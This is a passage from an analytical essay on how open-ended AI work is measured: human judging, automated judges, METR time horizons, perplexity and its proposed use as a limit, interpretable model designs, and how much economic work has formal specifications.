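The interrogators were judging who seemed human, and ability can make a witness seem less human. Their reasons were most often about linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and much less often about knowledge or reasoning. One reason was that the witness had made a typo. Verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, because knowing too much is a sign that a witness is a model. In one game, the interrogator picked ELIZA over a real person who had apparently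 been rude, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile."

GPT-4.5's two scores show the effect even more clearly. It won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it, although the persona only made it better at playing a person and gave it no new knowledge or skill.

Jones and Bergen say the test measures substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. This matters for fraud, and for jobs where customers insist on a human. But the bank wants to know which letter will help the customer, so it should ask its judges which one they would send, not which one a person wrote.

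### Written rules without proofs

Neither Mitsuku nor ELIZA came with a proof, so Mitsuku's 56% is a score for largely hand-written software and not for a verified system.

The score is still informative about verified systems. Suppose an engineer proved that Mitsuku never prints a number that could belong to a bank card. If the program already had this property, its replies and its 56% would stay the same. The score would fall only if the engineer had to change the program to make the proof possible, perhaps by blocking some replies or cutting back rules that were too complex to verify. The score of the best system of written rules is therefore a rough upper limit for verified systems made entirely of such rules. How far below that limit they would score depends on what the engineer wants to prove.

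Nobody knows how high that upper limit is today. ELIZA is about sixty years old, and Mitsuku's developers wrote their rules before language models could help much. An engineer could now ask a model to draft a hundred thousand rules for answering bank customers, then test and edit them. The resulting system might score well above 56%, and people could still analyse it, at least rule by rule.

### How far raters agree

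Human-judged scores depend on how reliable the judges are, and the judges in Google's study often disagreed. Five crowd workers rated each reply in the fixed conversations. They agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time on whether it was specific.

These percentages flatter the raters, because people who answered at random would also agree quite often. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

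alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For sense, alpha was 0.42. The observed disagreement was 24%, so the disagreement expected by chance must have been about 41%. Two labels drawn at random would differ that often if about 71% of all the labels were "makes sense" (2 × 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 0.41). For specificity, alpha was only 0.30.

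An alpha of 0.42 is low, and similar to the agreement between the three AI judges of OpenAI's rulebook, but the final score may still be reliable. If every reply has a right label, each rater is equally likely to get any label wrong, and the raters' mistakes are independent, we can use how often they agreed to calculate how accurate they must be and how often a majority of five would be right.

| | Makes sense | Specific |
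|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 76% | 66% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Implied accuracy of one rater | 86% | 78% |
| Implied accuracy of a majority of five | 98% | 93% |

On these assumptions, fairly careless raters produce good labels when they vote. Averaging over hundreds of replies removes still more of the random error.

The assumption that every reply has a right label is doubtful. One rater might hear "That's nice" as friendly and another as a brush-off, and neither would be making a mistake. The majority label then records the more common taste, and hiring more raters only measures that taste more precisely. Averaging the ratings doesn't remove a shared bias either. If nearly everyone prefers a breezy tone, a network trained on social media has an advantage in every conversation, whether or not its replies are useful.

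Adiwardana and colleagues found that people agreed less on more subjective questions, which is partly why they chose their two questions. This is a problem for the bank, because "Is the letter considerate?" is more subjective than "Does it make sense?" and much closer to what the bank wants to know.

Another approach is to keep only the cases people agree on. TASTE, a test from Anthropic, measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers often disagree about such proposals, so the test focuses on cases where they agree and scores a model by how often it matches them. This gives a much cleaner answer key, but it has the same problem as leaving out open-ended tasks. The contested proposals may be the ones where good judgment matters most, and a model's score on the easy cases may not carry over to them.

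### Comparing networks with professionals

In more recent tests, people judge whether the work is as good as a professional's, which is a more practical question than whether it makes sense. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues drew tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared a model's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. That result is more than a year old, so current models would very likely do better.

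The Remote Labor Index uses longer projects. According to Mazeika and colleagues, its 240 projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. 新智元 reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work, such as an animated advertisement with a supplied voiceover. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

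In the 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project. Claude Fable 5, which reached 15.8%, got $150 because it costs more to run. The 41.3% reported for Claude Fable 5.2 would be a gain of 25.5 percentage points within months, if human evaluators applied the same standard.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared about a month apart in 2025, and both used people to compare AI work with professional work. The best result was nearly 50% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so a score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other. Anyone who quotes a human-judged score therefore has to say which tasks people judged and what counted as success.

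Longer projects are not necessarily harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took freelancers longer. Models still fail at some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game by playing it. They can finish other jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, including some coding and digital art.

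All the systems in these results are trained networks, so the tests measure the gap between networks and people and provide no direct evidence about rule-based programs. But someone could enter a rule-based program in either test, because its work could also be compared with the professional's. Filling in a standard report might be a fair contest. On the jewellery and animation projects, a rule-based program would probably score close to zero, but that score would be an actual measurement of its performance.

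### When a model does the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers want to automate it. The Center for AI Safety adapted a leading AI agent to serve as a judge for the Remote Labor Index. The agent opens the AI's work and the freelancer's in the appropriate software, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version.

The developers calibrated this judge on four older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3% when people judged them. They adjusted a single threshold until the judge gave about the same figure. Then they used the judge on two newer models it had never assessed.

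| Models | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for calibration | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means that the two orders are identical. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is better than the last.

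Ranking systems in the right order isn't enough to measure a capability gap, because the gap depends on how far apart the systems are. Opus 4.8 did about 2.5 times as well as the older models according to people, but about six times as well according to the automated judge. The automated judge also nearly erased the difference between the two newer models, with a ratio of 1.05 compared with 1.33 from people.

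The Center for AI Safety attributes the faults that the AI judge misses to its limited skill with professional software. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry. AI agents are still weak at that kind of work, so an AI judge tends to miss the faults that the AI worker was unable to avoid.

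The revision process may be a second cause. In the 2026 round, a separate AI critic reviewed each piece of work, and the agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results. But it also selects for work that an AI approves, so the remaining faults may mainly be ones that an AI can't detect. An automated judge that misses similar faults would then score the work too highly, as Goodhart's law predicts.

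GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, though OpenAI says it can't fully replace them. This rate of agreement doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes cancel out. An average score can still be right if the grader makes equal numbers of mistakes in both directions, but the freelance judge made most of its mistakes in the AI's favour.

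The risk would be greater when comparing rule-based programs with trained networks. A judge calibrated on the stiff replies of a rule-based program might be far too lenient with a fluent network, just as the freelance judge was too lenient with newer models. An evaluator would need human ratings of both kinds of system to check for this leniency, and those ratings would already provide most of the comparison.

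### Tests of judgment

Some open-ended work is mainly judgment, such as deciding which research project is worth pursuing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and is best known for measuring their time horizons, began including such work in its tests in 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

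These measurements came mostly from software problems that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when they are scored on their work as a whole, not just on what an algorithm can check. For example, code can pass every automatic test and still be too messy for a colleague to use.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgment. In the first, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than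 people.

The models are improving at the first task. On METR's scale, they were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This suggests that a design near METR's bar can still not be worth using, much as Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised work that met 65% of their requirements.

The second task is relevant to automated judging because scoring an argument is an act of judgment. A model that scores arguments less well than people do is not yet a good replacement for human judges on open-ended work. METR seems to regard scoring arguments as an important skill, since it also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

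These results come from only a few tasks, and METR's own staff decided which designs were useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

Evidence from inside the AI companies is similar. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Faisal also reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For an 80% success rate, Naam put the time horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly five hours for Google and eleven for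 OpenAI, or 33 and 41 times as long. Records from two companies are limited evidence for such a large gap, but the direction matches METR's results.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results did not surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

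There is good evidence of a wide gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. On checkable software tasks, Faisal reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On freelance projects, the best success rate rose more than sixfold in under a year. On METR's design task, the models went from clearly below a bar to slightly above it. These three measures have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from another to see whether the gap has grown.

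The chasm also separates two kinds of work by the same networks, which is different from the gap between networks and analysable systems. A network can be worse than people at open-ended work and still be far better than a program made of written rules. Meena scored 7 points below people but 23 points above Mitsuku. Language models still fall short of METR's researchers on its judgment tasks, but a rule-based program probably could not have produced a design at all.

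## Scoring systems by how well they predict text

Human ratings are slow to collect, and the automated judge of freelance work was far too generous. An evaluator can score a language system without either by revealing human-written text one word at a time and recording the probability the system gave each word in advance. A computer can calculate this score exactly for any system that assigns probabilities to text, whether a trained network or a table of word counts. However, the score measures how well a system predicts text, which is a different task from writing a good reply.

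### Log loss and perplexity

Suppose a letter from the bank begins "I am sorry" and continues "for your loss". A model gives these probabilities to the three words that follow:

| Next word | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| for | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| your | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| loss | 0.8 | 0.223 |

Log loss is the average of the last column, and perplexity turns that average back into a number of options:

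log loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log loss)

Here the log loss is 0.536 and the perplexity is 1.71, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had faced 1.71 equally likely options at each step. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right word probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1, and one that guessed evenly among 50,000 words would have a perplexity of 50,000. Most models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

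### Zero probabilities and smoothing

The simplest word-count model, called an n-gram model, estimates each probability by counting phrases in its training text:

probability of the next word = count of the previous words followed by that word / count of the previous words

If "sorry for your" occurs 40 times in the training text and "loss" follows it 32 times, the estimated probability of "loss" after that phrase is 0.8. But if the training text consists of complaints about broadband, only "trouble" or "wait" may follow "sorry for your". The estimated probability of "loss" is then zero. If "sorry for your loss" appears in the text used for scoring, the perplexity is infinite because −ln 0 is infinite, however well the model predicted everything else.

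*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so infinite perplexity is little indication of how good a system is.

Smoothing removes the zeros by moving some probability to words that never followed the phrase in training. One method mixes the phrase counts with the overall frequency of each word. If one word in 10,000 is "loss" and the overall frequency has a weight of 10%, the probability of "loss" rises from zero to 0.00001 and the other two probabilities fall from 0.5 to about 0.45. The perplexity is then about 79, compared with about 160 if the weight is 1%.

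The choice of smoothing weight matters as much as the penalty for unsolved problems does in solver competitions, but it is less arbitrary. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so giving more probability to unseen words leaves less for the others. Too much smoothing therefore makes the perplexity worse, and the developer can find the best weight by trying several on held-out text.

Programs like ELIZA are harder to score this way. ELIZA's rules pick a single reply, which amounts to giving that reply a probability of 1 and every other reply a probability of 0. Its loss would be infinite unless a person wrote exactly the same words. An engineer could smooth these probabilities by mixing in a word-count model, but the score would then mostly measure the word-count model.

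### Very large word-count models

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the largest word-count model of its time by indexing 5 trillion tokens. Older models usually looked at most at the four preceding tokens. Their model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text and counts which tokens followed it. On the Pile, a varied collection of documents, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model limited to four preceding tokens.

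Liu and colleagues did not compute the model's own perplexity, because its zero probabilities could make it infinite. They mixed its predictions with those of Llama-2, a family of trained networks from 2023, and measured the mixture on the Pile's test set:

| Trained network | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 5.83 | 4.66 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 5.43 | 4.42 |
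| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 4.65 | 3.95 |

With the word counts, the 13-billion-parameter network predicted text better than the 70-billion-parameter network did without them. Adding the counts mainly requires more storage. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 12.6 terabytes for the 1.8 trillion tokens used for these results. A prediction from the index takes up to a fifth of a second and needs no graphics processor.

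People can trace any prediction of the word-count model to the documents that contain the matching phrase, but they can't trace Llama-2's share of the mixture this way. The table therefore shows how much an analysable part can add to a trained network, but not how much worse that part would do on its own.

Another hybrid puts the counting inside the network. An induction head is a small mechanism in a trained network that searches the current text for an earlier match and copies whatever followed it. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports that adding heads that match phrases of several tokens cut the perplexity of a 340-million-parameter transformer, the usual design for language models, by 6.7%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit of this kind can approximate the classical smoothing methods. This mechanism is now fairly well understood, but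 the rest of the network is as hard to interpret as before.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit has its own perplexity. It computes the probability of a whole text from simple distributions over single words, using only two operations. Product nodes multiply distributions that cover separate sets of words, and sum nodes use trained weights to average distributions that cover the same words.

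This restricted structure allows exact inference, which *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) defines as computing answers exactly in polynomial time, with work growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. For example, a circuit can give the exact probability of the first word of a letter when ten words in the middle are missing. A transformer directly gives only the probability of the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, accounting for every way to fill ten gaps would mean summing over about 10⁴⁷ combinations.

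The restrictions also make circuits worse at predicting text. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simple circuits with two-layer transformers on two standard text collections, using about 20,000 sequences of 64 tokens from the Penn Treebank and 200,000 sequences of 128 tokens from WikiText-103. The models represented the preceding text with between 8 and 128 numbers. The transformer had a lower loss than the standard circuit on both collections, and Zhao and colleagues trace the difference to two causes.

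The first is averaging. A circuit predicts the next word with a weighted average of a limited number of stored distributions. If none of them gives "loss" a probability above 0.3, the average can't either, even when the preceding words make that word nearly certain. A transformer adds up scores for each word and converts them to probabilities only at the end, so several weak clues can produce a confident prediction. When Zhao and colleagues gave the circuit this kind of output, it roughly matched the transformer on the Penn Treebank and narrowed the gap on WikiText-103. But the modified circuit's output is no longer a plain sum of products, so it probably loses some of the exact inference that justified using a circuit.

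The second cause is that a circuit's designer fixes in advance which groups of words the circuit combines. In "The form is attached", the verb immediately follows its subject, while in "The form that the manager you met on Tuesday sent is attached", eight words separate them. A transformer can connect different positions in each sentence. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits with a fixed structure did much worse on data where the connections varied.

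*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) nevertheless trained a circuit on the One Billion Word collection, which had been too large for most earlier circuits. The circuit significantly narrowed the gap to diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. The two diffusion models had perplexities of at most 137.9 and 40.24. These are upper limits because exact perplexity is too hard to compute for a diffusion model, though not for a circuit.

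Exact inference makes a circuit analysable in a narrow sense. Engineers can calculate exactly how likely the circuit is to write "loss", but not whether "loss" is the right thing to say, and the distributions it stores may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

### Sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made transformers easier to interpret by forcing most of their weights, the adjustable numbers that connect a network's parts, to be zero during training on Python code. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

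They then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and for each task removed every part of the network it did not need. They kept enough for a log loss of 0.15 on each task, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. When sparse and ordinary networks had equal loss on the training data as a whole, the parts that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse ones.

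The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that record to the end of the text. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The network made this error, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Their correct prediction of an unexpected failure is good evidence that they understood the mechanism.

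Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the alignment tax is the extra computation needed to match the original, the tax for sparse networks is between 9,900% and 99,900%. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the best models, but they hope to build readable ones up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

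The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, which took one researcher about a day each, and even the readable circuits have some parts that other tasks also use. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. This is progress towards a network that people can analyse, but nobody has interpreted a whole one, and a network trained on Python has no score for how well it predicts conversation.

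### From prediction to conversation

The best evidence that perplexity tracks the quality of conversation comes from Meena, Google's 2020 chatbot. Adiwardana and colleagues compared several versions and found that those with lower perplexity got better human ratings (R² = 0.93). The best version had a perplexity of 10.2. The result surprised them because other automatic scores had tracked human ratings poorly.

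All those versions were networks trained on the same kind of data to minimise perplexity. Even for Meena, the correlation covers only part of what people rated. Meena's filter and a better method of choosing words improved its score without retraining the network, so its perplexity did not change.

Applying Meena's trend to Mitsuku or the circuits would be a guess, because no comparable evidence exists across different kinds of system. Mitsuku, the largely hand-written chatbot, has a human rating but no perplexity. The circuits have perplexities, but nobody in these studies had people talk to them.

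Mixtures of Llama-2 and the word-count model had much lower perplexities than Llama-2 alone, but Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that adding the word counts might not help with open-ended writing, and might even harm it. The word-count model sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token, which sends the text off course. A perplexity test hides this problem because it always supplies the real preceding words, whereas a system writing its own text has to continue from its mistakes.

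Perplexity also gives every token equal weight. Suppose a 100-word letter contains the sentence "We will not charge you", and one model gives "not" a probability of 0.01 while a better model gives it 0.9. If both models give every other word the same probability, the worse model's perplexity is only 4.6% higher, even though leaving out "not" would tell the customer the opposite.

The way a model splits text into tokens can by itself change the score. If a model gives "for your loss" a total probability of 0.2, its perplexity is 1.71 when the phrase is three tokens and 1.31 when it is six. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would favor Anthropic's models. Dividing the loss by the number of characters solves this problem, but Meena's 10.2 on social media conversation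 still isn't comparable with Llama-2's 4.65 on the Pile, because some kinds of text are easier to predict.

Training on human feedback weakens the link further, because it rewards replies that people like, which may not be those they usually write. Suppose half of the bank's old letters open warmly and half open stiffly. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on that choice. If customers prefer the warm opening and further training raises its probability to 0.99, the perplexity on the old letters rises to about 10, even though the new letters get better.

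### The proposal to limit perplexity

Despite these problems, OpenAI's chief scientist wants AI companies to use perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) reported measurements of OpenAI's models and proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the proposal as at least partly a response to AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis that week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

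OpenAI measures a model's log loss on the company's unpublished code after pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. Small differences in the score can therefore accompany very large differences in ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

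Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Log loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
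|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index, and GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. All four are trained networks from one company, so they ought to be the easiest case for the measure.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity but prefer other ways of slowing development. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies. Such a comparison would not capture improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the published figures as showing that these improvements account for almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

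## How much valuable work has no formal specification

Perplexity compares systems on whatever text the evaluator picks, so it doesn't measure how much of the economy depends on such text. A developer needs that figure to apply the coverage rule. The railway example assumed that 30% of the work, by value, had a formal specification. Nobody appears to have published the real share for a whole economy. A rough estimate from US wages is between 3% and 16%, though much of that estimate is judgment.

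### Routine and non-routine tasks

Economists came closest to studying this question when they looked at which jobs computers change. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them. The paper's examples include driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, and trained networks can now do both.

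They model the output of an economy, Q, as:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added, a computer can replace a routine worker completely. Non-routine labour multiplies the result, so cheaper computers make it more productive. If β is 0.6, doubling R + C raises output by 32%, and an extra hour of non-routine work produces 32% more than before. But if N is zero, output is zero however many computers there are. The model therefore assumes that non-routine work is essential, which would justify counting the gap as infinite. Autor and colleagues chose the formula because it is easy to work with, so it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

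To measure tasks, they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners from the US Department of Labor had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They picked five scales and ranked jobs on each by their position in the 1960 workforce, so that the 1960 average was the 50th percentile.

| Kind of task | Rating that stands in for it | Change in average, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
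| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 centiles |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Fell |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. Their decline after 1970 happened mostly within industries and was greatest in those that adopted computers fastest. Each additional 10 percentage points in an industry's share of routine work in 1960 predicted a rank 19 points higher for computer use by 1997, although the routine share explained only 10% of the variation between industries.

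That routine share averages 40% because of how the index is built. Autor and colleagues gave all five ratings the same average, then divided the sum of the two routine ratings by the sum of all five, which guarantees an average of about two fifths. The index can rank industries, but it can't measure how much work follows explicit rules.

The ratings are also rough proxies for the tasks. Surgery, for example, requires finger dexterity but is not routine. Working to set limits, as when a machinist cuts a part to within a tenth of a millimetre, is the closest of the five ratings to a formal specification.

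"Routine" is also a wider category than "formally specified". A cashier follows explicit rules for refunds, and a shop can program those rules into a till, but the rules are a procedure, and the shop may have no separate statement of what a correct refund is. Some work that is far from routine does have a formal specification, such as proving a theorem, where a machine can check the finished proof.

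### Polanyi's paradox

Autor and colleagues explain the limits of programming with a remark from the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." A person can drive well without being able to explain how, and studying the theory of the motor car won't make anyone a good driver. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox. The paradox explains why programmers automated payroll decades before driving, even though most adults find driving easier.

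The paradox is about how people do a task, but with an open-ended task, such as the letter to Ms Okafor, they also can't fully define a good result. People can sometimes avoid both problems by changing the work. Autor and colleagues credit Herbert Simon with observing that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A robot that couldn't navigate a city street can move parts around a factory where everything has a fixed place. The bank could similarly replace letters with an online form on which Ms Okafor ticks "close the account of someone who has died". Closing the account would then have an exact specification, and nobody would write to her.

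Cash machines, an older example, took over many of the bank teller's tasks even though they couldn't verify a signature or chat while counting out the notes. Whether something was lost depends on how much customers valued the chat. The share of work with a formal specification therefore depends partly on how people choose to organise the work.

### Lists of tasks and what they are worth

The Department of Labor has since replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with O\*NET, an online database of what people do in each occupation. Researchers can combine it with wage statistics to estimate what a kind of work is worth. O\*NET has ratings for how relevant, important and frequent each task is, but none for whether the task has a formal specification, which is one reason nobody can look up what share of valuable work lacks one.

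For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by O\*NET ratings, could be done on a computer. This left 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter of all US wages.

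The $3 trillion is what people in those occupations earn for all their work, but GDPval covers only part of that work. It leaves out manual work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, such as an accountant's phone calls with an anxious client.

Very little of the remaining work has a formal specification. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the tasks in GDPval as precisely specified, but they mean that the instructions, written in ordinary English, include all the context a worker would need. Experts then compare the results, partly on style, structure and appearance, and two experts agree 71% of the time. The occupations in GDPval also tend not to be routine, since more digital occupations tended to involve more non-routine mental work.

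A researcher could repeat the GPT-4o step but ask whether a machine could check the result of each O\*NET task against an exact definition. This would be inexpensive and well worth doing. The main risk is that the model would label "process invoices" as specified because the words sound mechanical, when much of the job may be finding out why a supplier has charged twice.

### What people use chatbots for

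Records of chatbot use also indicate the demand for open-ended work. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that practical guidance, writing and requests for information made up nearly 80% of messages. In his newsletter Forklightning, co-author David Deming puts practical guidance at 28.3%, writing at 28.1%, information at 21.3% and computer programming at 4.2%. Among messages about work, writing rises to about 40% and technical help of all kinds to 10%.

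These figures are from 2025. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), guidance, writing and information are still the most common uses, in the same order, while making and analysing images and other media has grown to 7.8% of messages.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified Claude conversations by each one's main output. The sample covers Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, which handles longer office tasks.

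| | Conversation, advice and information | Writing | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans, 2025 | 49.6% | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude, chat and Cowork, 2026 | About a third | About a third | About a sixth, with other technical work |

On these figures, between two thirds and four fifths of chatbot use is conversation, writing or advice, and between 4% and 17% is code or similar work that a machine can at least partly check. The boundary isn't sharp, because some requests for information have an exact answer that a program could look up. In more than half of the writing messages to ChatGPT, users ask it to edit, criticise or translate text they supply, and a machine check that a translation keeps all the names and numbers would be a partial specification.

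The measured share of code depends heavily on what researchers count. In March, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by the job they resembled, and computing and mathematical tasks made up 35%, about twice the June figure for code and technical work. The difference is probably because someone who asks why a program crashes is doing a programmer's task but receives an explanation rather than code.

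The figures also leave out the products that programmers use most. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Including coding agents would raise the share of code, and counting computation instead of conversations would raise it further. In the June data on work, a conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median, so one app uses about as many tokens as 15 explanations.

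Tokens are a poor measure of value. Better-paid work tends to use more tokens, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many as conversations about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

Most code has no formal specification. When Anthropic rated how many decisions each kind of output leaves to the model, apps, websites and games were among the highest, and translations and calculations were among the lowest. A programmer can test whether the "pay" button on a website works, but not whether customers will find the site pleasant to use.

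Usage data doesn't represent the whole economy, because people bring chatbots the work that chatbots do well. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey had computing or mathematical jobs, similar to those jobs' share of Claude use, but only 4% of the US workforce has such jobs. Reweighting the data to match the workforce would shrink the share of code considerably and add a lot of cooking, nursing and driving.

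### The reach of formal methods

Engineers mostly write formal specifications where a mistake is expensive and hard to undo. Chip makers, for example, can't patch a circuit once they have sold it. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide certain numbers wrongly because a few entries were missing from a table, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with the flaw. Proofs about arithmetic circuits have since become a normal part of chip design.

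Railways use formal methods for signalling and train control. The software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, came with proofs of its safety-critical parts. Aircraft manufacturers use tools that can prove flight-control software never divides by zero or overruns its memory. Amazon's engineers write specifications in TLA+ for the designs of some cloud services, although a program can still implement a correct design incorrectly.

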